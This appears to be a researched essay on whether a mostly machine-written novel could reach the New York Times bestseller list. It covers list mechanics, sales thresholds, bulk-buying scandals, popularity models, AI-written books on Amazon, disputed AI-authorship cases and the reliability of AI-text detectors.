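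## How books reach the bestseller list

A book can become a New York Times bestseller by selling well for one week. Yucesoy, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Success in books*, found that 26% of the novels on the hardcover fiction list between August 2008 and March 2016 appeared only once. A machine could therefore pass the test with a book whose popularity doesn't last.

### How the newspaper compiles the list

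The Times counts sales from Sunday to Saturday. It says it gathers figures on millions of titles from tens of thousands of shops and online retailers, in an account that beSpacific reproduces from an Esquire article. It keeps the sellers' names secret, partly to protect them from pressure and partly so that nobody can "game their way onto the lists". Patrick Healy, the editor who oversees the bestseller team, told Horowitz-Ghazi that the data cover most of the books sold in the country.

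The newspaper weights these reports to represent shops nationwide but does not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot reproduce the rankings. The Hustle's *The murky math of the New York Times bestsellers list* describes a complaint by the thriller writer James Patterson, whose book ranked sixth on the list in a week when it ranked fourth in BookScan, a commercial database of print sales. Laura McGrath, who teaches the history of bestsellers at Temple University, told the same publication that the Times tracks only books it has already picked as likely bestsellers. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's "millions of titles", and the secrecy makes it impossible to check.

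Editors also make the final decision about which books appear on the list. In 1983 the novelist William Peter Blatty sued the New York Times for leaving out a book that he said had sold enough copies. The newspaper replied that the list was an editorial product rather than an objective count, and the courts accepted this. The Times could presumably leave out a machine-written book on the same ground, however many copies it sold.

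Miller (2000), in *The Best-Seller List as Marketing Tool and Historical Fiction*, writes that people in the book trade generally agree that bestseller lists do not accurately show the country's top sellers. Large publishers and booksellers still defend the lists' authority because they use them to sell books.

### How many copies it takes

No fixed number of sales guarantees a place on the list, because a book has to outsell its rivals in the same week and category. The best estimates come from Yucesoy and colleagues, who looked up the BookScan sales of 4,493 hardcovers that appeared on the list. In most weeks, the median novel on the list sold between 4,000 and 8,000 copies that week, and the median nonfiction book between 2,000 and 6,000. The fiction median passed 10,000 in summer. In early January, when late reports of Christmas sales probably raise the figures, the median was close to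 15,000 even in the lowest year.

The minimum sales needed to make the list are lower than the median, because half of the listed books sold fewer copies than that. In mid-August, listed books typically sold between 1,000 and 10,000 copies. But the study included places as low as 35th, and a list with only 15 places would be harder to enter. The Hustle suggests 5,000 copies as a rule of thumb, or 10,000 to be safe. It also cites the study for thresholds of about 3,000 in February and 10,000 in December, though these look more like typical sales than minimums. Reaching the top takes far more sales. Publishers Weekly (2023) reported that the leading hardcover novel sold 75,928 copies in one November week.

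Because the ranking is relative, a book can lose its place while its sales are rising. *Grain Brain*, a 2013 book by a neurologist, had its highest sales in December but dropped off the list that month because other books sold more. The ranking also depends on how quickly a book sells. A novel that sells 1,000 copies a week for a year, or 52,000 in total, may never be listed, while one that sells 6,000 in its first week and almost none afterwards probably will be. A developer who wanted the easiest way to pass the test would publish nonfiction in February and concentrate the publicity in one week.

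### Buying a place

In 1995 the business writers Michael Treacy and Fred Wiersema published *The Discipline of Market Leaders*. It then emerged that they had hired a firm to buy copies, reportedly spending about $200,000 on some 10,000 of them in small orders spread over dozens of shops. The book stayed on the bestseller list for 15 weeks. They denied any wrongdoing. Bestselling authors can charge higher speaking and consulting fees, which could easily have covered the cost.

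The same year, the Times began printing a dagger beside books with suspicious bulk sales, as a warning that doesn't disqualify them. Michigan Public (2019) reports that Donald Trump Jr.'s *Triggered* appeared on the list with one. In a more blatant case in 2017, the Times removed Lani Sarem's *Handbook for Mortals* from first place on a young-adult list after people in the trade noticed strange bulk orders. Healy concedes that "gaming does go on", and nobody knows how many schemes have escaped notice.

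For an AI company, $200,000 is a small advertising budget. If the company also published the book, it would get back roughly half of what it spent, because shops pass on about half the cover price to the publisher. A judge of the book test should therefore reject any book with a dagger and audit the sales of any book without one.

### What sells a book

Yucesoy and colleagues describe the sales of a bestseller with three mechanisms. Some books appeal to more people than others, a property they call fitness. Books that have already sold well attract further buyers, through friends' recommendations and displays in shops. And interest fades with time. Combining the three gives the total number of copies sold by time t after publication:

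S(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1)

Here λ is the book's relative fitness, μ reflects how soon its sales peak, σ reflects how slowly they decline, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers set m at 30 for every book. As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and total sales approach m × (e^λ − 1). John Grisham's *The Appeal* had a λ of 10.37, which implies lifetime hardcover sales of about 957,000. Because sales rise exponentially with λ, a book with a λ 10% lower would sell only about 339,000.

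λ includes the author's name, the publisher's marketing and the cover as well as the quality of the writing. The model can predict a book's total sales accurately after 25 weeks, but almost all bestsellers have peaked within 15, so it can't identify them in advance.

Most listed novels have their best week between the second and the sixth after publication. Few early buyers can have heard from a friend who has finished the book, so they must be relying on the author, the publicity or the reviews. The author's name seems especially important in fiction. The 2,468 listed novels were written by 854 authors, and Patterson alone had 51 of them. Only 120 of the novels, about 15 a year, were an author's first hardcover. Nonfiction was more open to newcomers, with 531 first books, but about half of the nonfiction bestsellers were biographies or memoirs, often by or about famous people.

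A better way to isolate the effect of an author's name is to change the name and keep the text. In 2013, J.K. Rowling published a detective novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, as Robert Galbraith. It had an established publisher and good reviews, but sold only about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain in its first three months. When a newspaper revealed that Rowling had written it, the same book went to the top of the bestseller lists. A machine that wrote as well as Rowling could easily fail the strict reading of the book test, which requires an unknown name.

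Publicity and timing can have the same effect on an old book. Italie (2026) reports in *2026's notable books include 'Yesteryear,' 'Regime Change' and the centuries-old 'Odyssey'* that Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey* sold hundreds of thousands of copies of existing translations. The naturalist Sy Montgomery told The Hustle that she paid for her own publicist and tour for *The Soul of an Octopus* after her publisher declined to fund one. The book made the list in the month of its release, though it might have done so without them.

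In *Success in books* (2019), Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues from the same research group tried to predict sales before publication. The publisher was a strong predictor in every genre. An author's previous sales were also very important for thrillers and mysteries, while the author's public visibility mattered more for literary fiction and religion. Large publishers choose manuscripts they expect to do well, so this does not prove that they can make any book sell.

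Once a book is on the list, the listing itself can increase sales. Shops move listed books to the front and cut their prices by as much as 40%, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Surprising Impact of the Bestseller List* (2004). The list comes out some time after the sales it reports, so Sorensen (2007), in *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, could compare sales before and after the public saw it. Sorensen also compared listed books with similar books that had sold enough to qualify but that the Times had accidentally omitted. Being listed increased sales modestly for the average book, much more for first-time authors and almost not at all for the best-known. This effect cannot help a machine's book reach the list, but if the book of an unknown author only just qualifies, the listing could make it a lasting success.

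### Predicting bestsellers from the text

Jodie Archer and Matthew Jockers make the boldest claim for the importance of the text to a book's success in *The Bestseller Code* (2016). They trained computer programs on nearly 5,000 novels, about 500 of which had been New York Times bestsellers. The programs measured thousands of features, such as the mix of topics, the rise and fall of emotion over the plot, and small habits of style. Bestsellers tended to concentrate on a few topics, often including close human relationships, and to use more contractions than other novels. Archer and Jockers report that the programs correctly distinguished bestsellers from other novels about 80% of the time.

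This is less useful than it sounds because bestsellers are so rare. Suppose 500 of 100,000 new books become bestsellers, and the program correctly classifies 80% of the bestsellers and 80% of the rest. It would pick 400 bestsellers but also 19,900 of the 99,500 other books, so only about 2% of its picks would be bestsellers. That is still four times the proportion among all books, so a company with a thousand cheap drafts might find the program worth using, but it would not know which draft would become a bestseller.

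Researchers also tested the programs on published novels that were already known to have become bestsellers or not. A harder test would be to register predictions about unpublished manuscripts and wait to see which become bestsellers. A few authors write many of the bestsellers, so a program can do well partly by recognising their habits. To rule this out, researchers have to keep all of an author's books out of the training data when testing on any of them. Even then, the program might be detecting popular genres or the work of experienced editors.

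Other researchers have linked style to success, but they don't always define success the same way. *Using Full-Text Content to Characterize and Identify Best Seller Books* (2022) describes an earlier study that used download counts as a stand-in for a book's visibility and concluded that measures of style were effective. People can download a free classic without wanting to pay for a similar book.

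The text probably matters, particularly for whether readers recommend a book after finishing it. But the Rowling case suggests that good prose, professional editing and favourable reviews are not enough, and most bestsellers sell quickly, which favours authors readers already know. On this evidence, the author's name and the publisher's support seem to predict a first week on the list better than anything a program can measure in the text.

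### The Music Lab experiment

Even if every author were unknown and no publisher advertised, luck could still decide which works became hits. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this with songs in Music Lab, an online experiment published in 2006. About 14,000 people, mostly from a website popular with teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate groups, each starting with zero downloads, in which people could also see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song.

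Different songs became hits in different groups. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among people who could not see download counts. In the eight groups that could see them, it ranked as high as first and as low as 40th. The songs were identical and the groups differed only by chance, so the gap must have come from a few early downloads that influenced later listeners. The most popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see the counts, and a larger share still when the researchers sorted the songs by popularity, as a bestseller list does.

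Quality still had some effect. Songs that did very well when counts were hidden rarely did badly when they were visible, and the worst songs rarely did well. Watts later wrote that a song among the five best had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five, so about half of the top five came from outside that group.

If books work the same way, a place on the list is fair evidence that a book is not terrible, but weak evidence that it is better than the thousands of competent books that missed the list. A single failure is even weaker evidence of the writer's ability. The comparison is imperfect because listeners could try a song for free in three minutes, whereas a novel costs money and takes many hours to read. Book buyers therefore have more reason to follow other people's choices, so luck may matter more for books than it did for songs. Reviews and free sample chapters partly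 offset this by helping buyers judge a book before they pay for it.

In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts reversed the counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Many songs kept some of their false popularity, although the best songs gradually recovered. This helps explain why authors buy their own books, since inflated sales figures can lead other people to buy a book.

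### A bestseller without early backing

"Theo of Golden", by Allen Levi, reached the list more slowly than most books. In 2023 Levi self-published the novel, which is about an elderly man who arrives in a small Southern town and becomes fascinated by pencil portraits of its residents. Italie reports that it was a word-of-mouth hit by mid-2025, that Levi had a contract with Atria, part of Simon & Schuster, by early 2026, and that he had sold a million copies by the autumn. Bransford (2026), in *Beware the anti-A.I. stampede*, shows it in second place on the Times list for print and e-book fiction in late March.

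By then, it had a large publisher behind it, but it had found readers first, which suggests that the story itself attracted many of its early readers. "Yesteryear", another of the year's most popular novels, had a very different start. Its author already had a following on TikTok, 15 publishers bid for the book, and Amazon MGM bought the film rights before it came out.

Of these cases, Levi's is the closest to what a machine would have to do under the strict reading, because he started without a famous name or a large advertising budget. But Americans self-publish millions of works a year, and journalists don't write about the excellent ones that sell few copies, so his success doesn't show that good self-published novels generally find readers. A human author can also visit bookshops and talk to book clubs, which is difficult for a machine writing under an invented name.

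### Many attempts

A company can make up for poor odds by publishing more books. If each has an independent probability p of making the list, the chance that at least one of n books does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each book independently has a 0.1% chance of becoming a bestseller, the chance of at least one bestseller is about 18% with 200 books and 63% with 1,000. Two hundred is realistic, since one author has already produced that many in a year with AI.

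For books with no marketing, 0.1% may be far too high. Yucesoy and colleagues say that fewer than 500 of more than 100,000 new titles make the list each year, although their own totals imply about 570. Both counts give an average of around 0.5%, but that includes books by authors such as Patterson and Grisham. If 0.1% of the 3.5 million works that Americans self-published in 2025 had made the list, that would have been 3,500 books, several times the number of hardcovers listed in a typical year of the study. Even 35 books would be only 0.001%, and at that rate 1,000 books would have a 1% chance of producing a bestseller.

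The books' chances are also probably not independent, because one model's stories tend to be alike. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company has found a formula readers like. If it has, each book has a 1% chance of making the list; otherwise, none has any chance. The average chance for a single book is still 0.1%, but extra books soon stop helping because the chance of at least one bestseller can't exceed 10%.

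| Books published | Independent, 0.1% each | Independent, 0.001% each | Shared formula, 0.1% each on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 18% | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3.0% | 10% |

The books would also compete with one another for readers and limited publicity. The company could vary its genres and models, which would make the attempts more independent, or advertise only the few books that sold best at first.

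Success can also carry over from one book to the next. The first three books in Taylor Anderson's *Destroyermen* series sold poorly, the fourth sold better, and the fifth was the first to reach the list. A company might build up readers in the same way by publishing a series under one invented name, but it would have to start again each time if it used a new name for every book.

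## AI-written books on sale

A company that published thousands of machine-written novels in the hope of one hit would have plenty of competition. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports about 100,000 new English-language e-books a month on Amazon between 2020 and mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, new travel books increased ninefold, self-help books fivefold and romances threefold, but literature and general fiction grew by only about 30%. The number of new books with an ISBN, the book trade's standard identifier, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, so most of the extra titles are probably self-published e-books.

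### How much readers like the new books

Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel measure a book's appeal by the number of readers who have rated it. Older books have had longer to collect ratings. To correct for this, the two economists recorded the ratings of about 330,000 randomly chosen books in February 2026 and again in April, worked out how fast ratings grow at each age, and projected every book forward to the age of six:

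adjusted ratings = r × e^G

Here r is the current number of ratings, and G is the sum of the monthly growth rates until the book is six years old. A book with 10 ratings and a G of 0.7 would count as having about 20 ratings. A book with no ratings gets a small number, based on how often such books later receive ratings.

Ratings are only loosely correlated with sales. In older Amazon data, the correlation between their logarithms reached 0.6 about seven months after publication. That is strong enough to use ratings to compare sales across thousands of books, but not to judge how well a single book sold.

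Average appeal fell further after 2022 in the fastest-growing quarter of categories than in the rest, as would be expected if language models caused the change. Across all 30 categories, a doubling of monthly releases went with a fall of about 35% in the typical book's ratings. But books at a given rank often did better, because they now held that rank among more books. For books ranked below about 600th in their category for the month, a doubling of releases went with more than twice as many ratings. Reimers and Waldfogel detected no change among the top 200.

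The top 200 in each of 30 categories every month adds up to 72,000 places a year, more than a hundred times the number of hardcovers that reach the Times list. A few machine-written bestsellers could be in those 72,000 places without affecting the result.

For the May 2026 revision, the economists also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through the AI detector Pangram. It found almost no AI text in books from 2020 to 2022, but some in 53% of those from 2025. Books with detected AI drew 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Most of this gap seems to reflect who uses AI, since newcomers and authors whose earlier books had done badly used it most. When the same author published both with and without AI, the AI books had 35% fewer ratings among books from 2023 and about 29% fewer among those from 2025. The difference between the two years is within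 the margin of error. No AI books were in the most-rated group in 2023, but by 2025 they had begun to appear higher in the ranking by number of ratings.

In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel used no detector and were more optimistic. They found better books just outside the top 100 in each category and estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value buyers get from books beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. The May version estimates a 7% gain for 2025. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the earlier one is a long-run projection, but the later one seems more trustworthy because it separates the AI books from the rest.

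### Authors who say a machine wrote their books

Openly machine-written books are older than language models. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* (1984) credited its odd prose and poems to a program called Racter. For *1 the Road* (2018), Ross Goodwin drove from New York to New Orleans with a neural network that turned input from a camera, a microphone and a GPS receiver into text, which he published unedited. The novelist Stephen Marche made the murder mystery *Death of an Author* (2023) with several AI programs and said they wrote 95% of the words. Tim Boucher has made hundreds of books with AI and reports earning thousands of dollars from them, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. In 2023 his typical book had a few thousand words, far short of 200 pages.

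In February 2026, the New York Times profiled a much more productive author, who is based in South Africa and calls herself Coral Hart. Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself* relays her claims that she produced more than 200 romance novels with models such as Claude, sold about 50,000 copies and earned a six-figure sum. During a video call with the reporter, a program turned instructions into a full novel in 45 minutes. Hart does not tell her readers about the AI because she thinks the stigma is too strong. *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software, reports that by November she claimed 370 novels since 2025 under 21 pen names.

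Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* doubts that this counts as success. Hart sells courses on writing novels with AI, so she has a reason to exaggerate, and the essay criticizes the newspaper for doing little to check her figures. Most of her books on the review site Goodreads have one or two stars. Her reported income is plausible given her reported sales, since $100,000 from 50,000 sales is $2 a copy, close to what Amazon pays an author for a $2.99 e-book.

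Even if every figure is right, Hart's books sold an average of 250 copies each. If she sold the 50,000 copies over a year, the 200 books together sold fewer than 1,000 copies a week, far fewer than a single novel on the Times hardcover list usually sells.

### Books whose authors deny it

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel "Shy Girl" in February 2025. Hachette released it in Britain and planned an American edition for spring 2026. In March 2026, shortly after the New York Times approached it with evidence of AI use, Hachette cancelled the American edition and withdrew the British one. Readers had been complaining about the prose for months, Publishers Weekly (2026) reports. Their evidence included constant similes and an adjective before almost every noun, according to University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026). Pangram's chief executive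 ran a test that rated 78% of the text as AI-generated, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*.

Ballard denies using AI and says that an acquaintance who edited the book did. Hachette has not said definitively who is right. The novel was far from a bestseller in Britain, where it sold about 1,800 copies, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*.

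Fourteen publishers bid for Jerry Falade's crime novel "Call Me, I'll Hide the Body", and PYMNTS's *The Real Question Isn’t Whether AI Wrote It* gives the winning price as $2 million to $2.4 million. His agents withdrew the book in the summer of 2026, before it was published, saying that they could no longer establish how he had written it. Schmidt's *AI Accusations and Book Publishing* reports that the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch got a Pangram result of 97% AI. Falade denies the accusation and calls it racially motivated. He has posted messages about the book from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, according to Substack's *An author’s $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use*. Nobody has proved that AI wrote the novel, but if it did, its manuscript impressed more publishers than most human ones do.

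Thélyson Orélien's French-language novel "C'était ça ou mourir" won a prize and became a bestseller. The jury of the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, dropped it from the long list after an anonymous account posted a result of 100% AI from the detector Pangram. Orélien replied that he drafted the book in 2019, according to Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026). The publisher Rowohlt later cancelled the German edition, citing undisclosed AI use. The News International's *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing* (2026) reports that Orélien still denies using AI to write the novel but admits to past plagiarism.

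The case against H.M. Wolfe's "Daggermouth" also depends partly on Pangram, which gave it a score of 60%. Hindustan Times traces the claim to a paper by Tuhin Chakrabarty, one of the researchers behind the experiment on imitating famous authors. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and Wolfe denies the allegation.

The table compares these cases with the rule that a person may supply at most one paragraph.

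| Book | What people contributed | One-paragraph rule |
|---|---|---|
| *1 the Road* | Goodwin built the system, chose the route and left the text alone | Fails; the input was a whole journey's data |
| *Death of an Author* | Marche planned the plot and steered the programs with many prompts | Fails |
| Hart's romances | Hart gives instructions; her own software starts from an outline; the amount of editing is unknown | Unclear; fails if the outline is hers and longer than a paragraph |
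| "Shy Girl" | Ballard says she wrote it and somebody else used AI in editing | Fails on her account; nobody has produced a prompt |
| "Daggermouth", Falade's novel and Orélien's novel | Each author claims to have written the book | Fails on the author's account; nobody has produced a prompt |

### How far to trust a detector

Pangram usually does best in comparisons of AI-text detectors. A University of Chicago team tested several on 1,992 human passages, some from novels, and on AI passages of the same kinds. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* reports that Pangram made almost no mistakes in either direction on medium and long texts. The company claims its detector wrongly flags human writing once in 24,000 cases, according to The Week's *Pangram*.

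Other detectors can mistake human writing for AI writing. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, tested five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022. Pangram scored every article 0% AI, while Sidekicker scored them between 71% and 100%, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. The Guild says that even a good detector should never be the sole basis for a decision. Old books can be misjudged because many detectors look for predictable text, and a passage is predictable to a language model that was trained on it. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) suggests this is why one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written part of a 2019 book.

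Pangram can also give contradictory verdicts on the same text. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer describes checking an old essay of his own. The program rated one section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written and the full 5,000 words as entirely human, both with high confidence. He also found that changing the text around a passage could change its verdict.

How much a positive result proves depends on the error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of bestselling novels are mostly machine-written, that a detector catches 90% of them, and that it wrongly flags a proportion f of the human ones. The chance that a flagged novel really is machine-written is

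0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × f)

With the company's figure of 1 in 24,000, this is over 99%, but it would be 48% if the true rate for novels were 1 in 100. Testing a book in sections also raises the chance of a false accusation. If someone tests a human-written novel in 200 separate sections, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, there is an 18% chance that the detector will flag at least one.

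A negative result is also weak evidence that a person wrote the text, because Pangram missed almost all of the fine-tuned models' excerpts in the imitation experiment. In a later study described by NPR, Pangram found AI in 37 of 40 academic papers that a person had rewritten, so human rewriting may hide AI use less well than fine-tuning does.

Authors accused of using AI often offer drafts as proof that they wrote their books. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote "Wild Horse Country" herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Such material helps support an author's claim, especially if it predates ChatGPT, but a model can write early drafts as easily as final ones.

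### Whether one has reached the list

Nobody has credibly shown that any of these books is both mostly machine-written and a New York Times bestseller, and no other proven case seems to have become public by early December 2026. "Daggermouth" is the closest candidate, but Hindustan Times does not name the bestseller lists the book topped. Even if Pangram's estimate that 60% of the text is AI-written were correct, a person would have written a large part of the book.

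An AI-written bestseller could already exist undetected. An author who used Hart's methods and had better luck would have good reason to keep quiet, and text from a fine-tuned model might get past any detector an editor tried. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, cited by Reimers and Waldfogel, 45% said AI assisted their work, though presumably few of them had it write whole books from one paragraph.

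### Obstacles that have nothing to do with the writing

LiFO's *Το μυθιστόρημα τρόμου «Shy Girl» αποσύρθηκε λόγω υποψιών για χρήση τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report on the cancellation, says that Hachette requires original work and asks authors to disclose any AI use, but that few publishers have clear policies. Some contracts now contain strict AI clauses. According to the Hindustan Times article, however, an executive at one of the five largest publishers said the company had decided against specific wording because the technology was changing so fast. The scandals may also make editors rely more on writers they already know, which would put a machine writing under an invented name at a disadvantage, along with unknown human authors.

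Self-publishing is much easier. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated text, even if they have edited it heavily, but not text that AI only helped them improve. It does not share this information with customers. Amazon also limits how many books an author can upload in a day. Reimers and Waldfogel cite 2023 reports that the limit was three, which would still let one account publish more than 1,000 books a year.

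Copyright is a more awkward obstacle, because a book that meets the one-paragraph rule may not qualify for it. The US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expression, and prompts alone do not count. Without copyright, a rival could presumably sell the same text for 99 cents, so a publisher would have less reason to pay for advertising and a film studio less reason to buy the rights. A human editor's additions could qualify for protection, but the strict reading of the book test allows people to correct only spelling and layout. Secrecy would reduce the risk of copying, since a rival would first have to learn that a machine wrote the book. Selling the book quickly would also help, because one good week of sales is enough to make the bestseller list.

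Many readers object to AI books on principle, although experiments have produced different estimates of how much an AI label lowers readers' opinion of a text. Elizabeth Ann West co-founded Future Fiction Press, which sells only AI-generated novels and labels them on Amazon. "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine," she told the New York Times, according to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*. West also sells courses on writing with AI, but this remark is more credible than most of her industry's claims because it counts against her own labelled books. Bransford, a former literary agent, expects that people will eventually care only whether a book is good, not whether AI produced it. In October 2026 a new French prize, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, invited books written with AI, provided their authors disclose the models and methods, according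 to The New Indian Express' *AI detection trap*.

Novelty could outweigh this hostility for one book. If 8,000 sales in a quiet week were enough, only about one American adult in 33,000 would have to buy it, and the others' dislike of the idea would not matter. A well-known AI company could get that much attention by publishing the prompt alongside the novel. But *1 the Road* and *Death of an Author* also had novelty and press coverage, and neither is known to have made the Times list. A publisher could instead release the book under an invented name and reveal a few weeks later that a machine wrote it, hoping for a jump in sales like the one after Rowling's unmasking. The strict reading, however, rules out that announcement until the book is on the list.
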